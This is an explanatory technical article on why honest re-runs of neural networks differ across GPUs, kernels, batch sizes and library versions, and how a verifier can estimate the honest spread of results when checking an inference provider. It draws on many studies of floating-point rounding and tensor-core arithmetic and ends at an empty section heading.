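# How much honest re-runs of a neural network differ across GPUs, kernels and library versions

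## Why an honest re-run can give different numbers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. For a large language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a score for every token that could come next. Someone who did not run the computation can check it by repeating it. A customer of an inference service may want to know that the service ran the model it advertised, and a state that has signed an agreement to restrain AI development may want to know what a rival's chips were computing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) calls the party that runs the computation the provider, and the party that repeats it under an agreed specification the verifier.

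The provider's and verifier's results are rarely equal, because their computers round numbers during the calculation. Suppose a provider reports a score of 11.375 for some token and the verifier gets 11.4375. Rounding could explain the gap, but so could a provider running a compressed copy of the model to save money. The verifier can't tell which from this one pair of numbers, and needs to know how far apart two honest results can be. The software's makers offer no help with this. *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a note in the manual for the widely used machine-learning framework PyTorch, tells users not to expect bit-identical results across releases or platforms, even from mathematically identical computations.

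### Rounding and the order of addition

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three-digit decimal numbers. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but three digits can only hold 1250, so the remaining 3.4 is permanently lost.

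FP32 stores a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven decimal digits of precision. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits each. FP16 keeps 10 bits for the binary digits after the leading one, while BF16 keeps only 7 and uses the other three to cover a wider range of magnitudes. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) stored 1.00012 in all three formats. FP32 was off by about 0.00000004, and both 16-bit formats rounded the number to 1.

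In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078125 apart. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, because the exact result, 1.003, is closer to 1 than to 1.0078125. Adding 0.003 again still gives 1. But if the computer adds the two small numbers to each other first, their sum, 0.006, is large enough that the total rounds up to 1.0078125. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped.

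| Format | Gap between neighbours from 1 to 2 | (1 + 0.003) + 0.003 | 1 + (0.003 + 0.003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0078125 | 1 | 1.0078125 |
| FP16 | 0.0009765625 | 1.005859375 | 1.005859375 |
| FP32 | about 0.00000012 | 1.00600004 | 1.00600004 |

The finer formats give the same sum for these three numbers in either order, but order can still change their results for other numbers. Yuan and colleagues added 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders and got different last bits even in FP32. Thinking Machines shuffled a list of eight numbers ten thousand times and summed it after each shuffle in ordinary Python, which carries about sixteen digits. They got 102 different sums, although the exact sum is zero.

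The BF16 example is overstated, because GPUs rarely add up a long sum in BF16. According to PyTorch, they typically multiply 16-bit numbers, keep the running total in FP32 (some chips allow a few reductions to lower precision along the way) and round to 16 bits when the sum is complete. Two orders of addition will then usually differ only around the seventh digit. The final rounding to BF16 removes most of those differences but enlarges the few that remain. For example, if two totals near 1 differ by one millionth and are equally likely to fall anywhere between two neighbouring BF16 values, a rounding boundary separates them in about one case in 7,800, and the stored results then differ by 0.0078125. On this rough estimate, a single matrix product with 4,096 outputs per token, applied to a prompt of 1,000 tokens, would contain about 520 such jumps.

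### What changes the order

An accelerator is a chip designed to do many calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's A100, H100 and L40S GPUs. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the accelerator, such as a matrix product. Most people use kernels from libraries instead of writing their own. The best-known libraries are Nvidia's cuBLAS, for matrix products, and cuDNN, for convolutions and other neural-network operations. A framework such as PyTorch calls these libraries, and an inference engine such as vLLM runs on top of the framework and serves requests.

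Each output of a matrix product is a sum over hundreds or thousands of products. To finish quickly, a kernel cuts this sum into pieces, hands the pieces to different parts of the chip and combines the partial results. The order in which it does this is the reduction order. One kernel may run through 4,096 products in sequence; another may add four blocks of 1,024 and then add the four totals. Both are correct, and they round differently. (Some kernels let parallel threads add to one memory cell in whatever order they arrive, which is called atomic addition and can change the order even between two runs of the same program.)

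The GPU's circuits fix part of the order in which numbers are added. Modern Nvidia GPUs do most matrix arithmetic in units called tensor cores. According to Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), an A100 with BF16 inputs adds eight products to the running total at each step, after aligning them all to the largest and cutting off the bits that fall outside a fixed window. Other GPU generations group the products differently, and no software setting changes this. Software determines the rest of the order. Libraries contain many kernels for the same operation and choose among them using rules that depend on the type of GPU, the shape of the matrices and the library version. Even one framework on one machine may offer several implementations of an operation. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists four interchangeable implementations of attention,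 the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and warns that their results may not match bit for bit because they accumulate in different orders.

Providers also group requests into batches, because a GPU processes many requests together more efficiently than one at a time. Mathematically, the requests in a batch don't affect each other. But batch size changes the shape of the matrices, and the software may use a different kernel or split up the sums differently for a different shape. The same request can therefore return slightly different numbers depending on how many other requests are in its batch.

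Large models need several GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of each layer across them, then adds up their partial sums in a communication step called AllReduce. Two GPUs group the terms differently from four, which can change the rounding. Pipeline parallelism places whole layers on different GPUs and copies the finished intermediate numbers from one to the next, which involves no rounding. Cankaya found that the model Mistral Small 3 gave identical outputs on one A100 and when pipelined across two or four. Pipeline parallelism can still change the order of addition indirectly, if the provider changes the batch size to keep all the stages busy.

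Differences also come from operations other than addition. GPUs compute fast approximations of exponentials, reciprocals and square roots in special circuits whose lookup tables vary between architectures. Cankaya measured errors of up to two units in the last digit compared with correctly rounded results. The sines and cosines that many models use to mark a token's position come from software libraries, and two versions of such a library can give different results for some inputs. A verifier who matched the reduction order exactly would still have to match these approximations and library functions.

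### Discrepancy and the honest spread

All these choices together make up a setup: the accelerator model, the kernels, the library versions, the number format, the batch size and the parallel layout. Write $f_c(x)$ for the list of numbers that setup $c$ produces from input $x$ with given weights. These may be the scores for the next token, or the hidden states (the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next). The discrepancy between setups $c$ and $c'$ on that input is

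$$d_{c,c'}(x) = \frac{\lVert f_c(x) - f_{c'}(x) \rVert}{\lVert f_c(x) \rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. If one setup gives (3, 4) and the other (3.03, 4), the distance is 0.03, the norm of the first result is 5, and the discrepancy is 0.006, or 0.6%. Cankaya uses the same measure for hidden states. Dividing by the norm makes layers and models of different scale comparable, at a price: one badly wrong number among thousands of correct ones can give the same value as a faint error in all of them.

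The definition requires that both setups receive the same $x$, which is easier to get wrong than it sounds. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. Their test runs on different GPUs crossed midnight, so the models received different texts. This alone made up to 37.6% of prompts diverge, which looked like a hardware effect until they pinned the date.

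An agreed specification rarely names a whole setup. In the scheme of Karvonen and colleagues it covers the model and its weights, the numerical precision, and the settings and random seed for choosing tokens. A provider who runs 4-bit weights where the specification requires BF16 has broken it, however small the effect. A provider who moves from one permitted GPU to another has not. The honest spread is the distribution of discrepancies that remain among setups which all follow the specification. If the verifier re-executes on setup $c'$, and the provider does a share $w_c$ of its work on each permitted setup $c$, the probability that an honest discrepancy is no larger than $t$ is

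$$F(t) = \sum_c w_c \, \Pr_x\left[\, d_{c,c'}(x) \le t \,\right]$$

with $x$ drawn from the inputs that the provider actually serves.

The weights $w_c$ are easy to overlook. Imagine a specification that permits two GPU types, A and B, and a verifier who owns only type A. Say the discrepancy is always zero between two runs on A and always 2% between A and B. If the provider does 97% of its work on A, then 97% of honest results match exactly and the 95th percentile of the discrepancy is zero. A verifier who sets the limit there will accept only exact matches and accuse the provider over every honest request that ran on B. If the provider later buys more of type B and splits its work evenly, the 95th percentile jumps to 2%. The arithmetic of neither GPU has changed. (The maximum is 2% in both cases, which is a reason to care about the list of permitted setups even when some are hardly ever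 in use.)

The spread of honest results depends not only on the model but also on the population of inputs, the list of permitted setups and the pattern of use. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and pool honest results from whichever GPU types and parallel layouts the verifier deems acceptable. For one of their models, pooling A100s with H200s widened the range. A longer list of permitted setups is convenient for the provider, but it also leaves more room for a dishonest result to pass as honest.

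Nobody can compute $F$ from first principles for a real service, so the verifier has to sample it. The verifier runs the same input on several stated setups, and each honest run is called a reference replica. It uses the differences between the replicas' results to judge how far an honest provider's result might lie from its own.

### One operation, one forward pass, a long run

The word "noise" covers quantities of very different size, and much depends on how much computation lies between the shared input and the comparison.

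Discrepancies are smallest when they come from a single operation whose inputs agree in every bit. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix products in FP32 through cuBLAS on an A100, an L40S and an H100. No product gave the same bits on all three. When two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, but the largest difference was only between 0.00000027 and 0.0000049 of the scale of the output. Some verification schemes work at the level of single operations. *TAO* (2025) sets tolerances for each operation separately, partly from measurements across hardware types, and narrows a dispute down to one operation to check.

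In a forward pass, the full computation from input text to output scores, two runs share only the initial input. Every later layer receives numbers that already differ slightly. *LLM-42* (2026), a study of deterministic inference, locates reductions in matrix products, attention, normalization and AllReduce, and a model repeats most of these in every layer. Cankaya compared hidden states of the model Qwen 2.5 7B under versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for GPUs, and found relative errors of 1% to 5% that built up with depth. These errors are at least two thousand times what Cooper and colleagues saw in one operation. Depth does not explain the whole gap, because Cooper and colleagues worked in FP32 and reported the largest single difference, whereas Qwen normally runs in BF16 and Cankaya reported an L2 distance. Still, a tolerance based on isolated operations would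 reject large numbers of honest forward passes.

Honest re-runs differ more in long generations, because a language model adds each token it picks to the text it processes next. Yuan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the top-scoring token, so there was no random sampling. They show one place where two honest runs diverged. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. After that token the runs were processing different texts, so the differences between their numbers no longer measured rounding. Across twelve setups (two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes), one BF16 reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy figure is coarse, since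 the contest has only thirty problems and 9 points is roughly three of them. But in FP32 the same twelve setups agreed on both accuracy and length, which strongly suggests that rounding caused the variation.

A verifier can avoid most of this last effect with teacher forcing, which means feeding both runs the same tokens at every step, regardless of what each would have picked. Karvonen and colleagues process the prompt and the provider's finished answer together in one pass (prefill) instead of having the model generate new tokens one at a time (decode). The differences between the runs then shrink back to the scale of a forward pass. They remain larger than those from a single operation because, even when the tokens match, the intermediate numbers that the model stores for earlier tokens carry rounding differences into later ones.

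Training has the same feedback, but through the weights. Each step computes with the weights that the previous step changed, so two honest runs drift apart even if they see the same data in the same order. The verifier therefore also has to hold the starting weights fixed, by loading a copy that the provider saved and re-running a short stretch of training from there.

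## Repeated runs on one fixed setup

A verifier's simplest experiment is to run the same input twice on the same machine. If the numbers differ, the setup has run-to-run nondeterminism, meaning that something that varies between runs, such as the timing of parallel threads, affects the result. If the numbers agree in every bit but change with the GPU, library version or batch size, the results are only non-invariant. People often call both "GPU nondeterminism", and both cause mismatches between honest parties, but a verifier has to measure them differently.

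NVIDIA distinguishes between repeatability on one GPU and repeatability across different GPUs. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes three settings for the summation routine in CUB, a library of basic parallel operations. With the loosest, the sum may change slightly at every call. The default gives the same bits on every run on one GPU, but may give different bits on another type of GPU because CUB can split the input into pieces of a different size there, according to the routine's reference page. The strictest gives the same bits on all GPUs and takes 20% to 30% longer on large inputs. For matrix products, NVIDIA gave a guarantee similar to CUB's default in a cuBLAS manual quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. It promised the same bits on every run with the same toolkit version, on GPUs with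 the same architecture and number of processor cores.

Suppose the provider reports a score of 11.375, and the verifier repeats its own run a thousand times and gets 11.4375 every time. It is tempting to conclude that honest results don't vary and that the provider cheated. But write $f_{c',r}(x)$ for the verifier's result in run $r$ on its setup $c'$. If that setup repeats exactly, then

$$f_{c',1}(x) = f_{c',2}(x) = \dots = f_{c',1000}(x) = f_{c'}(x)$$

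and the last 999 runs could not have come out differently from the first. The honest spread depends on the distances $d_{c,c'}(x)$ to the other permitted setups, and the verifier hasn't run any of those. Its thousand runs count as one reference replica. The reverse mistake is to demand an exact match on a setup that does have run-to-run nondeterminism. An honest provider would then fail even on an identical machine, and the verifier would need repeated runs to learn how far the results scatter.

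### How atomic addition changes a sum

When a kernel splits a long sum among blocks of threads that run at the same time, it must combine their partial sums. The easiest way is atomic addition, in which each block, as soon as it finishes, adds its partial sum to a single memory cell that holds the total. "Atomic" means that the hardware finishes one block's read, add and write before starting the next block's, so no contribution is lost, but the hardware does not fix the order in which the blocks add their sums.

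Suppose three blocks add their partial sums of 16,777,216, 1 and 1 to an FP32 cell that starts at zero. FP32 cannot represent odd integers from 16,777,216 upwards. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives a number halfway between two neighbouring FP32 values, and the standard rounding rule rounds it down to 16,777,216.

| Order of arrival | Cell after the first block | After the second | After the third |
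|---|---|---|---|
| 16,777,216, then 1, then 1 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| 1, then 16,777,216, then 1 | 1 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| 1, then 1, then 16,777,216 | 1 | 2 | 16,777,218 |

The GPU rounds correctly at every step in all three cases. The order of arrival depends on conditions that nobody records. According to Cankaya, these include which threads are waiting for memory, the cache contents, the clock frequency, the chip temperature, and the order in which the memory controller serves requests.

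A kernel can avoid the problem by having each block write its partial sum to its own memory location. Each block then increments a shared counter, and the last block to do so adds all the partial sums in a fixed order. The counter updates are atomic, but their order doesn't affect the result because adding integers involves no rounding.

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, compared two ways of summing numbers with atomic addition on a V100 GPU. They made 100 lists of a million numbers in FP64, a 64-bit format with about sixteen digits, and summed each list 10,000 times. When each block summed its share first and only the partial sums were added atomically, the errors approached a normal distribution whose mean and width depended on the data and the type of GPU. When every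 number was added atomically, the distribution was not normal. So even for a single sum, a verifier can't calculate a standard deviation from a few runs and assume that the usual limits for a normal distribution apply.

Fixing the order slowed plain sums by less than 0.2% on the V100 and by up to 7.8% on the newer GH200. On AMD's MI250X, the fastest method was a fixed-order one. Other operations slow down more. PyTorch's index_add adds rows of one array to chosen rows of another, and many rows may have the same destination. For a 1,000 by 1,000 array on an H100, the deterministic version took 161 microseconds and the atomic one about 13.

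Shanmugavelu and colleagues also ran the operations that PyTorch's documentation lists as nondeterministic, in a sweep of 10,000 runs on an H100. Only nine varied. The largest average relative difference per element for each of these ranged from 0.5 millionths (for cumulative sums) to 5 millionths (for index_add). Six of the nine showed no variation under some settings. Input size mattered most, since a larger array gives more opportunities for additions to happen in a different order. With large enough arrays, almost every run of index_add gave a unique output.

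These differences also reached the output of a whole model. The same researchers trained a small graph neural network, which classifies linked items using numbers collected from each item's neighbours, on 2,708 scientific papers and the citations between them. Its only nondeterministic operation was index_add. After ten passes through the data, 1,000 training runs produced 1,000 different sets of weights, though the models performed about equally well. When training was deterministic and only inference used atomic addition, about 12% of the output numbers differed between runs, by 2.6 millionths on average. When both used deterministic operations, every difference disappeared.

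### Repeat runs of language models

Language models use far fewer operations of this kind when they generate text. Thinking Machines gives two reasons. A batch usually contains enough separate sums to keep all of the GPU's cores busy, so each core can work through a whole sum alone. And where a kernel does have to split a sum, library authors have found cheap ways to combine the pieces in a fixed order. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on using language models to write GPU kernels, likewise describes unordered floating-point atomics as uncommon in modern forward passes. (They are more common in the backward passes of training.)

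Cankaya checked this on two libraries that people actually use, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers. He ran them unmodified on GPUs rented from two cloud companies, without switching on any options that force deterministic behaviour. The prompts were natural-language texts, typically 10,000 tokens long. He recorded log-probabilities from vLLM, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. He also recorded internal vectors from Transformers: the keys that attention uses to look up earlier tokens and, in some tests, the hidden states. He measured L2 distances between runs, and used teacher forcing when he compared generated text across conditions.

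With the setup fixed, the distance between runs was exactly zero in both prefill and decode. The most systematic test ran Qwen 2.5 7B ten times on each of seven GPU products with a prompt of 1,134 tokens, and the ten runs on each product matched bit for bit. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, also repeated exactly at contexts of about 120,000 tokens split over several GPUs. This is a harder case because such models have more ways to reorder work.

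Different cards of the same model agreed too. An A100 at one cloud company gave the same bits as an A100 at the other, although the two plugged into their servers differently. The defective cores that manufacturers switch off are in different places on different chips, but every card of one product has the same number of working cores, with the same wiring inside each. A verifier therefore needs access only to a card of the same product, not to the provider's own.

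If each repeat has an independent chance $p$ of not matching the first run, $N$ repeats will all match with probability $(1-p)^N$. Ten runs on each of seven GPUs give 63 comparisons with the first run on the same GPU, and with no mismatches, $p$ is below about 4.6% at 95% confidence. This doesn't exclude a rare fault, but it is strong evidence against atomic addition in any large operation, because that should have changed the results of nearly every run.

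Cankaya found exceptions among models with integer weights. To save memory, providers often store weights as small integers and convert them back to floating-point numbers during the calculation, which is called de-quantization. He tested Qwen 3 8B with weights compressed by two methods, AWQ and GPTQ. The AWQ version repeated exactly, and so did the GPTQ version when vLLM used the Marlin kernel. When he switched Marlin off, vLLM fell back on an older kernel, exllama, and the log-probabilities changed from run to run. Exllama adds partial results to the output with atomic addition. The large model Kimi-K2-Thinking also varied, and he traced this to its 4-bit integer de-quantization.

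In the GPTQ case, the model, weights and GPU stayed the same, and whether a repeat run gave zero distance depended on one kernel setting. A specification that names only "Qwen 3 8B, GPTQ, 4-bit" is therefore not enough to determine whether an exact match is possible.

### Autotuning

Repeat runs can also differ when every kernel is deterministic, if the software doesn't choose the same kernel each time. This can happen with an autotuner, which chooses a kernel by timing several during the run rather than by following fixed rules. For example, when a program calls a cuDNN convolution with a new size, an optional feature times several algorithms and keeps the fastest for the rest of the process. Because timings fluctuate, the next process may choose a different algorithm, even on the same machine, according to PyTorch's documentation. Different algorithms may add numbers in different orders,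 which can change how the results are rounded.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often an autotuner chooses a different kernel when it is rerun. They gave it 72 versions of a matrix-product kernel (18 ways of cutting the matrices into tiles, each with four ways of splitting the sums) and had it find the fastest for each of nine matrix shapes. They repeated the whole search three times on one A100. The choice changed for one of the nine shapes, where two versions were almost equally fast. The autotuner can also choose a different version without changing the output. On the shapes used for decoding, the 72 versions produced only four distinct outputs, because most ways of cutting up the matrices don't change the order of addition.

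A PyTorch developer tested whether changes in timing can change a model's results, in a code change recorded as SemanticDiff's *verify determinism with inductor benchmark script*. The script runs a model, distorts the timings that the autotuner uses, runs the model again and compares the results. The distortion changed the results of two language models, BERT and GoogleFnet, in the default mode but not in PyTorch's deterministic mode. drisspg (2025) suspected the same mechanism while investigating irreproducible results from an attention library: if several versions differ in speed by less than the timing noise, the autotuner may pick a different one on each run.

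Unlike atomic addition, an autotuner gives the same results within one process, but they may jump between a few fixed values when the program restarts. A verifier that does all its repeats in one process will therefore see perfect agreement and miss this variation. The kernel is part of the setup, so when the autotuner picks a different one, the setup changes without notice. In principle, the provider can simply switch autotuning off or record which kernel it chose.

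### Eighty answers to one prompt

Commercial language models give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the top-scoring token. This seems odd if forward passes repeat exactly. Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

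All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 had Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 had it as "New York City". Later differences brought the total to 80 distinct texts.

Thinking Machines attributes differences between repeated runs to server load. The batch size depends on how many requests are waiting at a given moment, and a different batch size can change the rounding enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The content of the other requests does not matter. *LLM-42* attributes the differences entirely to how the software performs each token's own sums, and Cankaya never saw a change when he replaced the text of neighbouring requests but kept their number the same.

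This explanation needs no randomness inside the kernels. Even if the batch size took only two values during generation, and each gave exactly repeatable rounding, there would be $2^{1000}$ possible sequences of batch sizes over 1,000 tokens. The runs produced only 80 different texts, which suggests that two tokens are rarely close enough in score for rounding to change which one is chosen.

As a check, Thinking Machines replaced the kernels that perform sums with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. This result alone does not quite establish that changes in batch size caused the earlier differences, because the new kernels would also have removed any atomic additions in the old ones. Cankaya addressed this by testing vLLM, the engine that Thinking Machines had modified, with its original kernels and a smaller mixture-of-experts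 model from the same family. He found that runs repeated exactly when the batch size stayed fixed. A more direct test would be to log the batch size at every step and confirm that completions with the same batch-size history match, which a provider could do by recording one integer per step.

### Are GPUs inherently random?

Most kernels in a language model's forward pass add numbers in an order that does not depend on which threads finish first. Unpredictable thread timing therefore does not change their results, even though the result of a floating-point sum depends on its order. Many writers nonetheless attribute irreproducible AI output to GPUs being random by nature. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two 2,048 by 2,048 BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* covers inference in dozens of setups, nearly all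 of which repeated exactly. Running several queues of work on the GPU at once, which ought to disturb thread timing, did not change the results.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company with a product to sell, reports the largest number of repeated runs. It describes an inference service in which outsiders can re-run any request and financially penalize a provider whose output differs by a single bit. The team ran 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines and computed a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each prompt with its scores and output tokens. The hashes matched across all 10,000 runs, which by the same formula as before puts the chance of a mismatch below about 0.03% per run. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100, so the test was sensitive enough to detect rounding differences.

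This result is weak evidence about ordinary services, however, because Alves and colleagues wrote their own matrix kernels, banned floating-point atomics, disabled autotuners and pinned the driver and library versions. They show that a provider can achieve exact repetition, and report that their matrix products run at 95% to 98% of normal speed. Cankaya's smaller experiment is better evidence that standard software usually repeats exactly without these measures. Karvonen and colleagues accept that one re-run and a test for equality are enough for verification when the model, implementation and device are fixed and the kernels are batch-invariant.

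Kernels that use floating-point atomics are inherently random. They include index_add, some integer de-quantization and, by default, the backward pass of several attention implementations. Results also look random to a customer, because the customer cannot know the load on the server.

Faulty hardware can also make repeated runs differ. During testing, Alves and colleagues traced some nondeterminism to faulty memory and dealt with it by turning on error correction. Repeated runs can't measure the honest spread, but they can help a verifier catch such faults. If a setup with no atomics and a fixed batch size gives two different answers, either the machine is broken or part of the setup has changed unnoticed, and the verifier should find out which before using that machine to check anyone else's results.

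## Changing the accelerator, the kernels or the library versions

If a setup gives exactly the same result on every run, honest results can differ only when the provider's setup differs from the verifier's. The two may use different GPUs, different kernels on the same GPU, or different library versions. These are hard to change one at a time. Swapping an A100 for an H100, for example, changes the circuits that do the arithmetic and often also the kernels that the libraries select.

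### Equivalence classes among 75 machines

The broadest survey, *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023), covers image classifiers, not language models. It compares the results of three classifiers on 75 machines, 64 computing on CPUs (ordinary processors) and 11 on NVIDIA GPUs. Every machine used the same software container, with version 2.5.0 of the framework TensorFlow, so library versions can't explain any of the differences. The survey sorts the machines into equivalence classes, groups that give bit-identical results on the same input. The CPU machines formed between 3 and 16 classes, depending on the classifier, and the GPU machines between 8 and 10. The predicted label rarely changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed these differences.

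On CPUs, one main cause of the differences was the width of the vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. A 256-bit instruction handles eight FP32 numbers and a 512-bit one handles sixteen, so the same long sum may be split into eight running totals on one processor and sixteen on another. For the middle-sized classifier, the two-core machines formed five classes that exactly matched the vector instructions their processors supported.

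The results also depended on the number of cores. When more cores share the work, each core's part can become too small for the widest instructions, and processors that gave different results before start to give the same ones. With two cores, the results from Intel's Ice Lake chips matched those of no other chips. With four, they matched those of the older Skylake chips, and with sixteen, every Intel generation after Ivy Bridge gave bit-identical results.

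On GPUs, outputs differed because of the choice of convolution algorithm. TensorFlow used an autotuner to choose it, and 39 of the 99 GPU outputs varied between runs. One P100 used six different sequences of algorithms in 33 runs and produced four different outputs.

Schlögl and colleagues also compared two GPUs of the same generation, a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070, layer by layer. Both used the same algorithm for the first 15 convolutions and produced bit-identical results. At the 16th, they used two variants of a matrix product that differ only in how they store the input, and the results still matched. The results differed in the last three convolutions, where the GTX 1650 switched to Winograd's algorithm, which transforms the inputs to save multiplications and therefore rounds at different points.

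The main text of the paper by Schlögl and colleagues gives every GPU its own class, but the supplement lists exceptions. For the smallest classifier, the GTX 980 matched the M60 and the RTX 2070 matched the T4. For the largest, all ten GPU products differed. Two T4s in different companies' clouds were always in the same class.

The number of classes does not measure how far apart they are, so a verifier who wants to set a tolerance needs the distances as well. On 14 CPU configurations, the middle-sized classifier gave 9 classes in FP32 but only 3 in FP16, even though two distinct FP16 results must differ by at least one part in about 2,000 in at least one value.

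### How tensor cores of different generations add

Two GPUs can give different results for the same language model, even when they run the same algorithm, because their tensor cores round differently. NVIDIA does not document the details of this rounding. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked them out by having tensor cores multiply small matrices whose computed product depends on the core's design.

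To learn which numbers a tensor core adds together, researchers took a sum of sixteen products and a running total, and made some of the numbers very large, with signs that cancel, and the others very small. A tensor core cuts off digits too far below the largest number in a step, so a small number that shares a step with a large one disappears. If the large numbers have a step to themselves, they cancel before the small ones are added, and the result is the same as if the large numbers had been zero. On Ampere GPUs, the only group of two or more large numbers that gave this result was the running total with the first eight products. An Ampere tensor core therefore adds eight products to the running total, rounds, and then adds the other eight. Lovelace behaved like Ampere, while Hopper tensor cores add all sixteen products in one step.

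The limit also differs between Ampere and Hopper. Badash and colleagues added 1, −1 and a tiny third number, which they made smaller until the answer became zero. On Ampere the smallest number that survived was $2^{-24}$, about 0.00000006, while Hopper kept one more binary digit. Both drop the excess digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) gives the widths as 25 and 26 bits, where Badash and colleagues give 24 and 25, apparently because it also counts the leading digit.

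Researchers have disagreed about how tensor cores round. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), which describes the Volta, Turing and Ampere generations in formal logic, rejects an earlier conclusion that they round toward zero. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) argue in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that hand-made tests can mislead because they only find features someone thought to test for. They therefore compared software models with real GPUs on ten million random inputs and corrected the models until every bit matched. Badash and colleagues' models also reproduced 100,000 random matrix products exactly, which is good evidence that tensor cores do truncate in the cases they tested.

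A short sum shows how much the design can matter. Take three products of FP16 numbers:

- 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- 1 × 1 = 1
- 4,096 × (−4,096) = −16,777,216

Three of the sixteen products are nonzero. Those in positions 1 and 2 sum to 16,777,217, and the one in position 9 is −16,777,216, so the exact total is 1. An A100 (Ampere) adds the first two in its first step and has to store the result in FP32, which cannot represent 16,777,217, so it stores 16,777,216. Its second step subtracts 16,777,216 and leaves 0. An H100 (Hopper) adds all three products before it stores anything, and gets 1.

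If the third product moves to position 3, the A100 also gets 1, because its first step then includes all three products. The table also covers NVIDIA's older V100, as described by Khattak and Mikaitis, and AMD's MI100, as described by Khattak and colleagues.

| GPU | FP16 products per step | Binary digits kept below the largest number's leading digit | Result with positions 1, 2 and 9 | Result with positions 1, 2 and 3 |
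|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | all | 0 | 1 |

Badash and colleagues open their paper with the sum 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. They report a result of 0 on an L40S (Lovelace) and 0.0020 on an A100 (Ampere). These results conflict with their later finding that Lovelace and Ampere GPUs add in the same way. In their model of Ampere arithmetic, anything below 0.00195 is dropped when added to 65,504, so both GPUs should give 0. Their model of Hopper arithmetic keeps digits down to 0.00098 and gives 0.00195. The reported 0.0020 therefore looks like the result of an H100, which is a Hopper GPU.

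The special-function units, which approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, probably add little to the difference between two results. Cankaya ran through the possible inputs and recorded the exact outputs. The errors were at most twice the gap between neighbouring FP32 values. The gap between BF16 values is 65,536 times as wide, so a difference of that size changes the stored BF16 number in only about one case in 33,000.

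### The same model on different GPUs

Even a simple operation can give different results on two GPUs. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) summed 10,000 equal products whose exact total is 1. In FP32, an A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905.

Cankaya measured the effect of such differences after a whole forward pass by comparing hidden states across the seven GPU products from his FP16 repeat-run test of Qwen 2.5 7B. The products formed four equivalence classes, within which the hidden states agreed: both versions of the A100, two versions of the H100 together with the H200, the A40 alone, and the L40S alone.

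| L2 distance | A100 | A40 | H100 and H200 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.450 |
| A40 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| H100 and H200 | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.456 |
| L40S | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.456 | 0 |

Cankaya did not divide these distances by the size of the hidden states, so they are not directly comparable with relative errors such as the 1% to 5% between CUDA versions. The distances are remarkably similar to each other, as we would expect if each class had rounding errors of about the same size but unrelated to those of the other classes. Any two classes would then be about equally far apart, however similar their chips.

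The A100 and A40 are both Ampere GPUs, but they differ about as much as an A100 and an H100. This pair doesn't fit Cankaya's conclusion that the non-zero distances mark boundaries between architectures. The two GPUs also have different compute capabilities, which are NVIDIA's version numbers for GPU processors. Khattak and Mikaitis list 8.0 for the A100 and 8.6 for the A40. A specification that permits "any Ampere GPU" therefore permits at least two classes of GPU with different results.

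The tensor cores alone don't explain the table either. The A40 (Ampere) and L40S (Lovelace) are the furthest apart, although Badash and colleagues found the same addition scheme in both architectures. If that finding holds for these two cards, at least some of the difference must have another source, most likely the choice of kernels. That choice is known to differ between an A100 and an L40, a close relative of the L40S.

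### Accelerators from other makers

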